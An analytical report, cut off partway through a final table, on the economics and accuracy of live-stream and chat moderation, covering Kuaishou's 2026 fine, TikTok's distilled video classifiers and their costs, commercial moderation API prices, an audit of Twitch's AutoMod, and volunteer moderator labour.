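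The Beijing branch of the internet regulator took a similar view and fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan, about $17 million, on 6 February 2026. Cao's *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (2026) reported that the regulator found the company had not promptly fixed weaknesses in its systems or acted immediately to stop the illegal material. The regulator relied on the Cybersecurity Law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology*. The reported findings do not mention the 1:50 ratio, and it is not public whether Kuaishou met it that night.

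In December Kuaishou told investors that it started its emergency plan "at the first instance". After the fine it acknowledged that it had not responded fast enough, according to The Standard's *China fines Kuaishou over 17 million for failure to curb offensive content*.

The fine is the only cost with a firm figure, and it was small for a company of Kuaishou's size. Kuaishou's 2025 revenue was 142.8 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Kuaishou Technology (1024) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, so the fine was less than 0.1% of annual revenue, or about seven hours' worth. Live streaming brought in 9.7 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, an average of 4.4 million an hour. If Kuaishou earned nothing from live streaming between 10 pm and 2 am, it lost about 18 million yuan at that rate. Evening hours are probably worth more than the average, however, and the estimate leaves out lost sales commissions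 and advertising.

The company's share price soon recovered. The shares closed 3.5% lower on the day after the attack, at HK$64.35. Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026) reported that they fell 2.4% on the day of the fine, to HK$71.30. That was still above their price before the attack. The publicity may also have brought in users, since Kuaishou had risen from 46th to second in Apple's Chinese download chart by the afternoon of 23 December. Nobody has published the cost of repairs and new security, or put a figure on the harm to viewers.

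### What a surge does to a review team

Li's article and Caixin's both describe automation overwhelming human moderators. Whether 17,000 accounts would overwhelm a team depends on how suddenly they arrive and how busy the team already is.

Take the platform with 40,000 channels again. Its 800 moderators on duty need two minutes for each flag, so together they can handle 400 a minute. Ordinary false alarms, at 0.1% of clips, account for 120 of those. If 17,000 obscene streams started at an even pace over 90 minutes, they would add about 190 flags a minute and the team would keep up. If they all started at once, clearing them would take about an hour:

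time to clear = streams waiting ÷ (flags the team can handle per minute − ordinary flags per minute) = 17,000 ÷ (400 − 120) ≈ 61 minutes

The Kuaishou attack was probably closer to the sudden case, since Li describes large numbers of accounts starting to broadcast simultaneously.

The team in this example spends only 30% of its time on ordinary flags. A manager trying to save money would see that as waste and cut the team until flags filled, say, 90% of its time. On a normal day nobody would notice much difference. But a team of 800 that was 90% busy could take on only 40 extra flags a minute, so the same 17,000 streams would take seven hours to clear.

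Keeping moderators in reserve is expensive. To maintain one moderator per 50 channels during the attack, the platform would need 340 more on duty at once. Covering those positions around the clock would take about 1,430 extra employees, who would have little to do almost all year. No one could tell from the quarterly reports whether a platform had such a reserve at 10 pm on a particular Monday.

Poorly designed software can make the backlog much worse. If it flags every 20-second clip separately, 17,000 obscene streams generate 51,000 flags a minute, more than 100 times what the team can handle. Grouping the flags by stream removes most of that load. Replacement accounts are harder to deal with, because each one costs the attacker almost nothing but takes up another two minutes of a moderator's time.

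A complete shutdown clears the backlog by treating every channel as a violator. In the example, it would stop all 17,000 obscene streams along with 40,000 harmless ones, so its recall would be 100% and its precision 30%. That may be the right choice if nothing else works, but it would cut off the platform's users just as a successful attack on its servers would have.

Letting the software cut streams without waiting for a moderator would do far less damage. Obscene streams are normally rare, but during the attack they make up 30% of the total. If a classifier catches only two thirds of obscene clips and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, more than 99% of the clips it flags during the attack will be obscene. If errors were independent from clip to clip, ten minutes of automatic cutting would stop about 1,200 of the 40,000 harmless streams by mistake. The platform could limit automatic cutting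 to periods when flags arrive at many times the usual rate, and restore the harmless streams afterwards.

Fong proposed restricting every new account until its behaviour shows that it is legitimate. A milder version would limit how many first-time broadcasters can start each minute. With a limit of 200, the 17,000 accounts would need 85 minutes to get on air, and the moderators in the example could remove them as they arrived. But genuine beginners would have to wait in the same queue as the bots. The limit would also not affect stolen accounts that had broadcast before, and it is still not known whether the attackers used any.

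## How TikTok checks live streams by machine

A platform's software largely determines how much work reaches its moderators, but little research has been published on software for live video. Yew and colleagues, engineers at TikTok, presented some in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. They report how accurate their system is at several thresholds, how fast it runs on a particular processor and how it changed what users watched.

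Most of these figures concern unauthorized broadcasts of sports, television shows and films, and a classifier for violence would probably do worse. Unauthorized broadcasts can last for hours and often look much like earlier ones. TikTok also had 2 million clips labelled by people to train its classifier on, whereas Facebook had very few videos of real shootings in 2019.

### From a 20-second clip to a decision

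The system checks each 20-second clip in two ways at once.

The first check is a classifier for known violations. It turns the frames and sound into numbers, combines them and produces a score. With frames alone, a small version of the classifier found 14% of violating clips at 90% precision, and adding sound raised that to 40%. Sound may help because a film's soundtrack stays recognizable when somebody crops or covers part of the picture.

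The second check compares the clip with clips from past violations. A vision model converts each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar clips. The software then searches an index of past violations for the nearest embeddings. The index links each embedding to its neighbours, so a search can follow the links towards the best match without comparing the clip with everything stored. For 90.5% of test clips, the five nearest results included at least one correct match.

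Matching embeddings resembles hash matching but tolerates much larger changes to the picture. The system needs a lot of storage because it searches billions of video segments. The engineers found that embeddings of 128 numbers worked almost as well as embeddings of 768. At four bytes per number, the embeddings for a billion clips would take up about 0.5 terabytes instead of 3.1.

Similar pictures are weak evidence in live video, where many hosts sit in front of similar backgrounds and use the same on-screen graphics. A second model therefore re-ranks the candidates by comparing the new clip with each old one, using both the frames and the transcribed speech.

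The last step, aggregation, looks for several matches in a consistent order. Suppose minute 10 of a stream matches minute 3 of an old recording. If minute 11 matches minute 4, the gap is seven minutes both times, and somebody is probably replaying the recording. If minute 11 matches minute 45 instead, the resemblance is more likely a coincidence.

Without aggregation, the matching check flagged 0.39% of what it examined, 0.35% correctly and 0.04% wrongly. Aggregating over five clips let the engineers accept weaker individual matches, which raised correct flags to 0.44% without increasing wrong ones. Compared with no aggregation, aggregating over 15 clips cut wrong flags to 0.01% but also lowered correct ones to 0.34%. These rates of wrong flags are all below the 0.1% assumed in the worked examples above, though replayed recordings are easier to detect than violence.

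TikTok then applies fixed rules to the classifier's scores and the matches to decide what happens to the stream. It also keeps retraining the classifier. Software selects the clips from live traffic that should improve the classifier most, and people label them. The processing figures do not include the continuing cost of this labelling.

### Why TikTok did not use its best model

The most accurate classifier in the paper was a large multimodal model, which handles pictures, sound and text together. The engineers started from LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, added sound input and trained it on TikTok's labelled clips. They decided against running it on live streams because of "resource constraints".

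They used the large model to train a small one instead, a technique called distillation. The large model scores unlabelled clips, and the small model learns to reproduce those scores. A score carries more information than a yes-or-no label because it also shows how doubtful a case is. Unlabelled clips are also plentiful, since a platform with 40,000 channels on air produces 7.2 million of them an hour.

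Training reduces two measures of disagreement between the models. One is the average squared difference between their internal signals just before the final score. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares their probabilities:

divergence = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the large model's probability for category i and qᵢ is the small model's. If the large model gives a clip a 70% chance of being a pirated match and a 30% chance of being harmless, while the small model gives 50% to each, the divergence is about 0.08. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

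The paper's main measure of accuracy is average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate.

| Model | Average precision | Recall at 80% precision | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.03% | 70.71% | 55.03% |
| Small | 71.05% | 57.21% | 39.70% |
| Small, after distillation | 75.84% | 66.70% | 47.37% |

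Distillation closed 53% of the gap in average precision. It closed 70% of the gap in recall at 80% precision, but only half at 90% precision, the level TikTok uses for automatic action. At that level, the large model would catch about 550 of 1,000 violating clips and the distilled model about 474.

The re-ranking model's improvement from distillation is unknown, because the table's row for the small model before distillation repeats the classifier's figures in every column. That is almost certainly a copying error. After distillation, the model's average precision was 74.82%, against 77.60% for a large model.

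A large model isn't automatically better at this task. Yew and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, without training it on TikTok's data. Its average precision on the classification task was only 8.29%. Newer models may do better, but a general model would still have to learn what TikTok counts as a violation.

The Gemini result is also a clue to how the engineers built their test. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 15.32%. A program that flagged every clip would get exactly both of Gemini's scores if 8.3% of the test clips were violations. If that explanation is right, violations are probably much more common in the test than in ordinary live video, and the test's precision figures would not apply to live video. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, the threshold that gives 90% precision in the test would give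 about 50%. TikTok may well set its thresholds on live traffic to avoid this problem.

*Deja Vu in Plots* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses distillation for live video. A large model compares evidence from different streams and passes what it finds to a small model during training. The small model can then recognize patterns that recur across streams, without the large model running during the broadcast. Two of the researchers work at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

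### How many streams one processor can check

TikTok's engineers measured how many queries per second several versions of the classifier could handle on one Nvidia A10, an older and fairly modest graphics processor. If each query is one 20-second clip, the cost follows from two formulas:

streams per processor = clips per second × 20

cost per stream-hour = hourly rent of the processor ÷ streams per processor

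The table assumes a round price of $1 an hour to rent an A10, and the costs rise or fall in proportion to that price.

| Classifier | Clips per second | Streams per processor | Cost per stream-hour | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million parameters | 14 | 280 | 0.36 cents | 77.53% |
| 520 million | 28 | 560 | 0.18 cents | 74.90% |
| 520 million, with condensed input | 46 | 920 | 0.11 cents | 75.08% |
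| 240 million, with condensed input | 56 | 1,120 | 0.09 cents | 73.46% |
| 75 million, with condensed input | 87 | 1,740 | 0.06 cents | 71.05% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. "Condensed input" means that the software averages neighbouring pieces of the input before combining pictures and sound, which leaves less to compute. None of these versions used distillation, which changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. The distilled model should therefore run as fast as the 75-million-parameter version. It would then have a higher average precision than either 520-million-parameter version, at about half the cost of the cheaper one.

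A platform with 40,000 channels live at once would need 23 processors to run the smallest model, costing about $200,000 a year. The largest model in the table would need 143 processors and cost about $1.25 million a year. Neither estimate includes spare capacity for busy evenings.

The paper gives no speed for the large model that TikTok declined to deploy, which is not the 650-million model. If the large model processed one clip per second on the same processor, each processor could cover 20 streams, at 5 cents per stream-hour. The same platform would then need 2,000 processors, costing $17.5 million a year. On that assumption, a gain of four percentage points in average precision would multiply the processing bill by 87, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

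Processing is probably a small part of the total cost. If, as assumed earlier, 0.1% of clips raise false alarms and each takes two minutes to review, an hour of streaming takes 0.36 minutes of a moderator's time. At $15 an hour, that costs 9 cents, more than 150 times the cost of the smallest classifier.

Moving from the 75-million model to the 650-million one adds 0.3 cents per stream-hour, which weakens the case for always choosing the cheapest model. At $15 an hour for review, the larger model would pay for itself if it saved 0.7 seconds of review per hour of video. TikTok may have had other reasons to use a small model, such as a shortage of processors or a need to run many other checks on the same machines. But the published speeds don't show that a medium-sized model would have been too expensive.

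### Using a large model on some of the video

A cascade, with a cheap model in front of the large one, is another way to get some of the large model's accuracy. Its cost follows from the escalation rate:

cost per stream-hour = cost of cheap check + escalation rate × cost of dear check

If the 0.06-cent classifier escalates 5% of what it checks to a hypothetical large model that costs 5 cents, the total is about 0.31 cents, or about a sixteenth of the cost of running the large model on everything.

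*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade of this type for uploaded videos on platforms that receive hundreds of millions a day. Its first stage discards low-risk videos and sends the rest to a large model. *StreamSense* (2026) adapts the idea to live video. A light model processes the stream continuously and sends selected moments to a large one. It can also wait for more of the stream when there is too little context for a decision.

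The large model in a cascade can't catch anything that the first stage discards, whereas distillation improves the first stage itself. A cascade also becomes more expensive during an attack. On the 40,000-channel platform, an escalation rate of 5% means the large model is checking about 2,000 streams at any time. If 17,000 obscene streams appeared, as on Kuaishou, and the first stage escalated them all, the large model would have to check about 19,000. A distilled model would still cost the same per stream.

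Platforms can combine the two methods, and large models are becoming more common for moderation. The system in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* supports more than 100 regions and uses a model that processes pictures, sound and language together.

### What vendors charge

A platform without its own system can pay another company to check its streams, and some vendors charge by the minute. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists detection of explicit content in streaming video at $0.12 a minute, after 1,000 free minutes a month. Amity's *Livestream Moderation*, an older page from a company that sells social features for apps, lists a price of $0.135 a minute to check pictures and sound for five categories of content, including violence and pornography.

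Other vendors charge for each frame and add a fee for audio. Stream's *Moderation API pricing* lists $4.00 per 1,000 frames of live video and $0.06 per minute of audio. Hive's *Pricing* lists $3.00 per 1,000 images and $0.03 per minute of audio. Chinese companies charge much less. The price in Tencent Cloud's *Live Stream Moderation* is about $0.23 per 1,000 screenshots and $0.0021 per minute of audio. Alibaba Cloud's *Video Moderation 2.0 and billing* lists 30 yuan per 10,000 frames for its live-stream service and 1.215 yuan per hour of audio.

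The table gives these prices in dollars per hour of video with sound, except for Google's service, which checks only the pictures. The conversion uses seven yuan to the dollar and excludes free allowances and discounts.

| Vendor | One frame a second | One frame every five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | $18.00 | $6.48 |
| Hive | $12.60 | $3.96 |
| Amity | $8.10 | $8.10 |
| Google Cloud | $7.20 | $7.20 |
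| Alibaba Cloud | $1.72 | $0.48 |
| Tencent Cloud | $0.95 | $0.29 |

Checking fewer frames saves money, but Alibaba Cloud, which takes one frame a second by default, warns that longer gaps between frames raise the risk of missing violations. Something visible for two seconds will always appear if a frame is taken every second, but has only a 40% chance of appearing if one is taken every five seconds.

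Google's price is about 12,500 times the 0.06 cents calculated for TikTok's small classifier. That isn't a fair comparison, for several reasons.

In sample output from Google's documentation for live explicit-content detection, the software rates the video about once a second, while TikTok's classifier gives one result per 20-second clip. This difference accounts for a factor of 20 in the gap between Google's price and TikTok's processing cost, but Google's price per rating is still more than 600 times TikTok's cost per clip.

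The TikTok figure also covers only the classifier. It leaves out decoding the video, transcribing speech, the matching check, spare processors, engineers' pay and the labelling of millions of clips. A vendor's price has to cover most of these costs, plus sales, support and profit. Large customers rarely pay list prices, and Stream advertises discounts of up to 75%. Google's service looks for sexual content and TikTok's classifier mainly looks for copyright violations, so neither could replace the other.

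Even so, these differences would not easily close the gap. If including everything left out made TikTok's cost 100 times higher, it would be about 6 cents per stream-hour, a fifth of the lowest price in the table. A large platform therefore has a strong reason to build its own system, though a small one might not recover the cost of labelling the clips.

Amazon's cloud division charges $0.20 to $2.00 an hour to take in a live stream, depending on the type of channel, according to its *Amazon Interactive Video Service pricing*. Delivering the stream to viewers costs extra. Google's check would cost at least 3.6 times as much as taking in the stream, whereas TikTok's small classifier would add less than 0.3% to that cost. Amazon's prices are not the same as its own costs, but the classifier is clearly a minor expense compared with the video service.

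Alibaba's prices also suggest that large models are getting cheaper to use. The company charges 45 yuan per 10,000 frames for checks that use a large model, only 50% more than for its ordinary live-stream check. Some of the large-model checks also use small models, which may keep the cost down. Alibaba's costs could be very different from its prices, so the prices don't prove that TikTok could afford its own large model.

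Two of the biggest American vendors are withdrawing older products. Google ended support for its video service on 14 September 2026, will shut it down a year later and recommends its Gemini models instead. Amazon closed its streaming video analysis to new customers on 30 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Video*. Google's list price therefore shows what such checks have cost, but it is a poor guide to what a new customer would pay in 2028.

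### Delays and thresholds

Once a clip is complete, the classifier takes about 0.4 seconds and the matching check about 4. If a violation starts at a random point in a clip, the classifier returns its first result covering any of the violation about 10 seconds later on average. That clip may contain only a second or two of the violation. The first clip that shows the violation throughout ends 20 to 40 seconds after the violation starts, so a reliable result can take up to about 40 seconds from the classifier and 44 from the matching check.

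Averaging scores over several clips improves accuracy but adds delay. In the engineers' tests, averaging over five minutes raised average precision from 75.84% to 78.49%, close to the large model's 80.03%, but recall at 90% precision fell slightly, from 47% to 46%. The paper labels this a test of the matching check, but the starting figures are identical to the classifier's, so the label is probably wrong.

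Averaging over a longer period delays action. Suppose that harmless clips score 0.05, violating clips score 0.99 and the system acts when the average reaches 0.90. With a one-minute average, it would act after three violating clips, or one minute. With a five-minute average, it would act after 14, or 4 minutes and 40 seconds. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but lose some of the gain in precision. A five-minute delay matters little for a pirated football match but more for a shooting. In Buffalo, Twitch cut the stream less than two minutes after the first shots.

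TikTok requires 90% precision for automatic action. At that level, about one flag in ten is wrong and the software misses 53% of violating clips. Sending the less certain cases to human moderators catches more violations but gives the moderators a much harder mix of clips.

The paper's figures allow an estimate of that mix. Out of 1,000 violating clips, the classifier catches about 474 at 90% precision, along with 53 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 80% precision raises these numbers to 667 and 167. If moderators reviewed everything between the two thresholds, they would get 193 violating clips and 114 harmless ones, so 63% of their cases would be real violations. Going down to 70% precision would add 89 violating clips and 157 harmless ones, so only 36% of the added cases would be real violations.

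Commercial systems use a similar pair of thresholds. By default, Amity flagged a stream for an administrator when the software's confidence passed 40%, and ended it automatically above 75%. Customers have to check past decisions to find out how often the software is right at a given score, because a score of 75% does not mean it is right three times out of four.

The company, now called social.plus, advises new customers to spend the first week or two mainly recording results and to be conservative about ending streams automatically. It suggests raising the threshold for human review if more than 30% of flags are false or if moderators fall behind. TikTok's estimated false-flag rate of 37% would already be too high by that rule. Raising the threshold reduces moderators' workload, but the platform will miss more violations, and how much that matters depends on what the violations are.

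### What changed for viewers

TikTok ran A/B tests on its live service, giving some users the old system and others the new one. The old classifier used only pictures. The new one, which added sound and distillation, reduced views of streams with known violations by 1.2% and the time users spent watching them by 2.7%. The average view therefore became about 1.5% shorter, as one would expect if the system was also cutting some streams off sooner.

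Yew and colleagues call the 1.2% reduction statistically significant, but it does not fit the confidence interval they report (the range of plausible values) unless the two figures are in different units. A reduction is plausible given the better test scores, but its exact size is uncertain.

Upgrading the matching check reduced views of unwanted streams by 0.6% and views of duplicate streams by 2.33%. It also reduced the number of streams flagged for sensitive issues by 0.25%, which the paper reports as an improvement. But a fall in flags could mean either that there were fewer violations or that the software missed more of them.

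The paper's abstract gives the matching check 76% recall at 80% precision, but the detailed results show 66% for the re-ranking model. The higher figure might include the later aggregation step, or it could be a mistake, since the re-ranking model reached 75.4% recall at 70% precision. The lower figure is safer to use.

A longer test found larger effects. The classifier alone reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and adding the matching check reduced them by another 2 to 4 percentage points, which gives the 6–8% reduction reported in the paper's abstract.

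A classifier that can find two thirds of violating clips may reduce unwanted views by only 8% because the software acts alone on fewer than half of them, and viewers may already have watched much of a stream by the time it does. TikTok presumably also kept using its moderators, user reports and other tools for both groups, and they would have stopped some of the same streams. If 10% of unwanted views were on streams that only the new system caught, and 40% of those views would have come after the catch, total unwanted views would fall by just 4%.

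The result also depends on how TikTok identifies unwanted streams. If it counts only those that its systems or moderators eventually find, the better system will find more in its own group and so record more unwanted views there, which would make the test understate the benefit. Streams that nobody identified would be missing from both groups.

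## Twitch's automatic chat filter and its volunteer moderators

Twitch viewers talk to the streamer and to one another in a text chat beside the video. They sent 45 billion messages in 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Twitch recaps top trends from the 900 million hours of watch time* (2025), or about 1,400 a second on average. A chat message is easier to check than a broadcast because it is short and complete before anyone else reads it. Twitch can therefore stop an abusive message before it appears, whereas it could cut the Buffalo stream only after the shooting had begun.

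### How AutoMod works

AutoMod, the filter that Twitch launched in December 2016, rates each message by category and level. It holds back any message whose rating reaches the strictness that the streamer has chosen. According to Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016), the sender gets a notice that moderators will review the message. The channel's moderators, who are chosen by the streamer and usually unpaid, then accept or reject it.

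Twitch's developer documentation lists eight filter categories, including misogyny, bullying, swearing, and race, ethnicity or religion. Strictness runs from 0 (no filtering) to 4, and a streamer can set each category separately or choose a preset. Preset 3, for example, filters racism and misogyny at level 3 and bullying at level 2 but does not filter swearing. Streamers can also block words they choose.

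In May 2017, about 20% of chat passed through AutoMod, according to *AutoMod 2.0* (Petrocelli, 2017). More recently, Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven* reported that over 80% of channels used it.

AutoMod is a blocking check, but only flagged messages wait for a moderator, and the rest appear almost at once. Every flag needs a moderator's decision, so if nobody is on duty, a harmless message that AutoMod holds stays hidden.

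### What the 2025 audit found

For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, a paper presented at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested Twitch's filter, AutoMod, from outside the company. They chose Twitch partly because a stream without tags is effectively private, so they could post hateful messages without exposing anyone outside the team. One program posted the messages, another recorded what an ordinary viewer would see, and a third recorded what AutoMod held and why.

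The team collected more than 107,000 comments from four datasets and sent about 300,000 messages, including repeat tests, in December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning their accounts, so they had to create about 30. For the main test, they set AutoMod's four filters against discrimination to maximum.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages stopped (recall) | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
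| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Sentences by the language model GPT-3, with the hate mostly implied | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter posts, with the hate implied | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

At the strictest setting, the filter missed 78% of the hateful messages, and 94% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate, it was as likely to block a harmless message as a hateful one.

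The share of hate that was caught also varied by target. The paper's introduction gives the lowest rate as 12.3%, for hate about race, ethnicity and religion, but the detailed results show a lower rate for disability, 10.6%. AutoMod didn't make all of the catches. Some messages, most of them containing specific slurs, disappeared before they reached the chat or the moderators' queue, apparently because Twitch blocks them across the whole site.

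Making the filter stricter barely helped on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where recall was 5.3% at level 1 and 6.4% at level 4. A streamer who moves the setting from lowest to highest would catch about one more in every hundred hateful messages of this kind.

### A filter that leans on single words

The clearest evidence that AutoMod responds to slurs comes from an experiment with 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. When the researchers replaced the ordinary name of each targeted group with a slur for that group and sent the messages again, AutoMod caught all 110.

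The swap made the messages more offensive, so catching them was correct. But they were already hateful, and the slur alone was enough to change the result. The paper also reports that 89.8% of the missed messages contained no profanity. This is weaker evidence, because much of the test material was chosen for having hate without slurs, so even a perfectly even-handed filter would have missed mostly messages without profanity.

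AutoMod also blocked harmless sentences. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when the speaker clearly means them in "an empowering way". The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, including one that began "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod stopped 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its maximum.

These percentages apply to sentences built around words likely to set off the filter, so they don't mean that AutoMod stops nine in ten harmless messages.

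A filter that depends on words is also easy to evade. The researchers disguised 50 offensive phrases with spaces, punctuation, altered spelling and similar tricks. AutoMod caught every phrase in its original form but only 4% under some disguises. It did better with the most notorious slurs, and recognized nearly every version of the n-word unless the letters were reversed.

Together these tests suggest that AutoMod relies so heavily on particular words that it misses hate expressed without them and blocks harmless sentences that contain them. Changing the strictness can't fix both errors. A streamer who permits a word so that viewers can discuss it also permits its use as abuse.

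This does not prove that AutoMod is just a word list. Twitch describes it as machine learning, and a trained classifier can come to rely on a few words if those words separated the hateful examples from the harmless ones in its training data. Nobody outside the company can inspect the model to check whether this happened.

AutoMod also seems to evaluate each message separately. It stopped 35 of 100 hateful messages, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. But the added messages were unrelated, so even a filter that used context might have produced the same result. A better test would use messages whose meaning depends on the previous one, such as "yes, all of them" after a question about whom to deport. Some classifiers that check AI models' output do process the whole exchange.

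### How far the results apply to real chat

The researchers could measure recall in the audit because every message in their private test channel already had a label. Recall is very hard to measure on a live platform. Twitch can count the messages it removes, but to count the ones it misses, somebody would have to read and label a large sample of the rest.

The labels have faults too. For SBIC, the team counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, so many people would object to some of the "harmless" posts that AutoMod stopped. For ToxiGen, the team kept only sentences that another classifier had confidently rated hateful or harmless. All the text was in English, and none came from Twitch, where messages are often a few words of slang or a row of small images.

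The false-alarm rate in particular can't be right for ordinary chat. According to GameDaily's report on Twitch's 2020 figures, AutoMod and blocked-word lists removed 160 million of 57 billion messages, or 0.3%. If AutoMod had stopped 16% of all messages, it would have stopped about 9 billion. Many channels used a weaker setting or none, and moderators released some held messages, but these facts are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Most chat probably contains few of the words that set off the filter.

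Precision, on the other hand, is probably worse in real chat than the 56% in the test, where nearly half the messages were hateful.

The audit also had no human moderators. In a real channel, moderators could release harmless messages the filter had held and delete hateful ones it had missed. The optional Smart Detection feature, which the audit did not test, learns from those decisions. The 22% is therefore the recall of the filter alone, and the recall of the filter and moderators together is unknown.

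Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication. The paper mentions no reply, and Twitch does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit.

### Whether speed is to blame

The paper does not establish whether AutoMod relies on words because live chat leaves no time for a better method. Its emphasis on how quickly live platforms must moderate suggests this explanation, but the researchers did not measure how long AutoMod takes or test whether a slower version would do better.

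The researchers' comparison with other models gives some reason to doubt the explanation. They gave seven openly available language models Twitch's written rules and asked each to judge 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. The smallest model had only 2 billion parameters. Some of the models may have seen these public datasets during training, which would raise their scores, but the gap is very large.

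A model of that size can probably judge a line of text in well under a second, since TikTok's smaller classifier processes a whole video clip in that time. The cost does not look prohibitive either. If Twitch sent its rules to the model with every message, at about 700 tokens a time, 45 billion messages a year would come to 31.5 trillion tokens. At an assumed $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost about $3 million a year. A model trained on the rules in advance would cost much less, because Twitch would not have to send them with each message.

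Other filters make the same mistakes outside live chat. Shukla and colleagues cite an audit by Hartmann and colleagues of commercial, general-purpose moderation services, most of which also missed implied hate and blocked harmless mentions of minority groups.

Training data may matter more than speed. Researchers at the University of Southern California argued that existing classifiers had been trained on data from sites without live chat, according to USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023). They used 4,583 comments that human moderators on Twitch had acted against. A method designed for live chat improved detection by 35%.

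Moderators' attention could also be the scarce resource. If a more sensitive filter held another 1% of Twitch's messages, moderators would have 450 million more to review each year. At five seconds each, that would take 625,000 hours.

### The people who do the rest

Channel moderators can delete messages and suspend or ban viewers from the chat. According to Twitch's *Moderation and Safety*, they are often viewers who have followed the streamer from the beginning. A streamer can appoint any number of them. Twitch sets no staffing ratio for chat, unlike Chinese platforms, which need one moderator for every 50 channels.

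In the first half of 2021, 87.8% of live viewing time on Twitch was in channels with volunteer moderators or user-made moderation programs, according to *Who Moderates on Twitch and What Do They Do* (Seering and Kairam, 2023). Those volunteers and programs removed more than 37 million messages in the six months.

Seering and Kairam surveyed 1,053 adult moderators in the United States in December 2020. Kairam worked at Twitch during the research. Only 3.6% of the people they emailed completed the survey, though the respondents matched the wider group in how they used Twitch's moderation tools. In the previous month, 75% of respondents had welcomed newcomers, the most common task, while about 63% had deleted messages and 61% had banned or suspended someone.

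Moderators do more policing in channels with larger audiences. In channels averaging more than 100 viewers, 79% of moderators had banned or suspended someone, and 47% had dealt with a targeted attack on the streamer or other members. In channels with two viewers or fewer, the figures were 52% and 17%.

Experienced moderators seem to reduce hateful chat. The ADL's *Politics gaming culture and content moderation Twitch* compared streams by the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with one by the television host Jimmy Fallon, and attributed the difference in hateful chat mainly to the number of experienced moderators. The comparison covers only a handful of events with different audiences, so it can't show how much each extra moderator helps.

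Li, Cai and Wohn interviewed 19 volunteer moderators on Twitch for *Ignoring As a Moderation Strategy for Volunteer Moderators on Twitch* and found that some deliberately ignored messages to cope with the load. Wohn's earlier *Volunteer Moderators in Twitch Micro Communities*, based on 20 interviews, describes the emotional labour of moderating. Some moderators are under 18, according to *Streamers face bigger problems than we know and their platforms need to help*.

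Problems that volunteers find do not always reach Twitch's paid safety staff. Only 15% of the moderators in the survey had reported a user to the company in the previous month. In 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Twitch did not automatically notify its professional staff when a volunteer identified child sexual abuse material (*Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*). Twitch said that when users did file reports in 2025, it responded to 85% of them in under ten minutes.

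### What the volunteers' time is worth

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many moderators Twitch has or how many hours they work. The nearest figure is for Reddit, a discussion site that also relies on volunteers. Li, Hecht and Chancellor used moderators' private activity logs to estimate that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At about $20 an hour, the median wage for similar paid work, that time was worth $3.4 million a year.

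Twitch's 2020 figures support a similar minimum estimate. Channel moderators removed 47.4 million messages by hand, and streamers and moderators issued 6.2 million permanent and 7.7 million temporary bans. If each action took five seconds, this work would have taken about 85,000 hours, worth $1.7 million at $20 an hour.

That estimate leaves out the time moderators spend reading chat while nothing is wrong, which is probably most of the job. If 1,000 channels were on air at any moment, each with one moderator paying attention, the moderators would work 8.8 million hours a year. Replacing them with paid staff at the same wage would cost about $175 million. This is a hundred times the first estimate, almost entirely because it includes the time spent watching.

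Volunteers arguably don't give up much of the time they spend moderating, because many would be watching the stream anyway, and 57% of the moderators in the survey saw their role partly as socializing with viewers. The wage of a replacement is therefore a poor measure of what volunteers give up to moderate. It is a better measure of what Twitch would have to pay if they stopped.

Twitch neither hires nor pays its volunteer moderators, so their work does not appear as a cost in its accounts, and it has no payroll record of their hours. The company's spending on paid moderators and software therefore understates the labour needed to keep its chat usable.

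Relying on volunteers also weakens Twitch's financial reason to improve AutoMod. Volunteers delete the insults the filter misses and release the harmless messages it holds. Twitch doesn't pay for this work, although it may lose money later if streamers or viewers leave. A company that screens users' private conversations with an AI model has no such volunteers, so it must pay people to review the flags or let the software decide.

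## What platforms spend on moderation, and what happened at Omegle and Kick

Twitch's accounts leave out the hours its volunteers work, while the safety budgets other platforms publish often include work other than moderation, such as computer security or running servers.

### Safety budgets as a share of revenue

| Company | Published spending | Share of revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
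| Facebook | Over $13 billion from late 2016 to September 2021 | About 4% | Safety and security, including contractors who moderate content |
| TikTok | Over $2 billion a year | 5% to 10%, if revenue is between $20 billion and $40 billion | Trust and safety, possibly with support for creators |
| Roblox | $878 million in 2023 | 31% | Trust and safety, plus the computers and networks that run the games |

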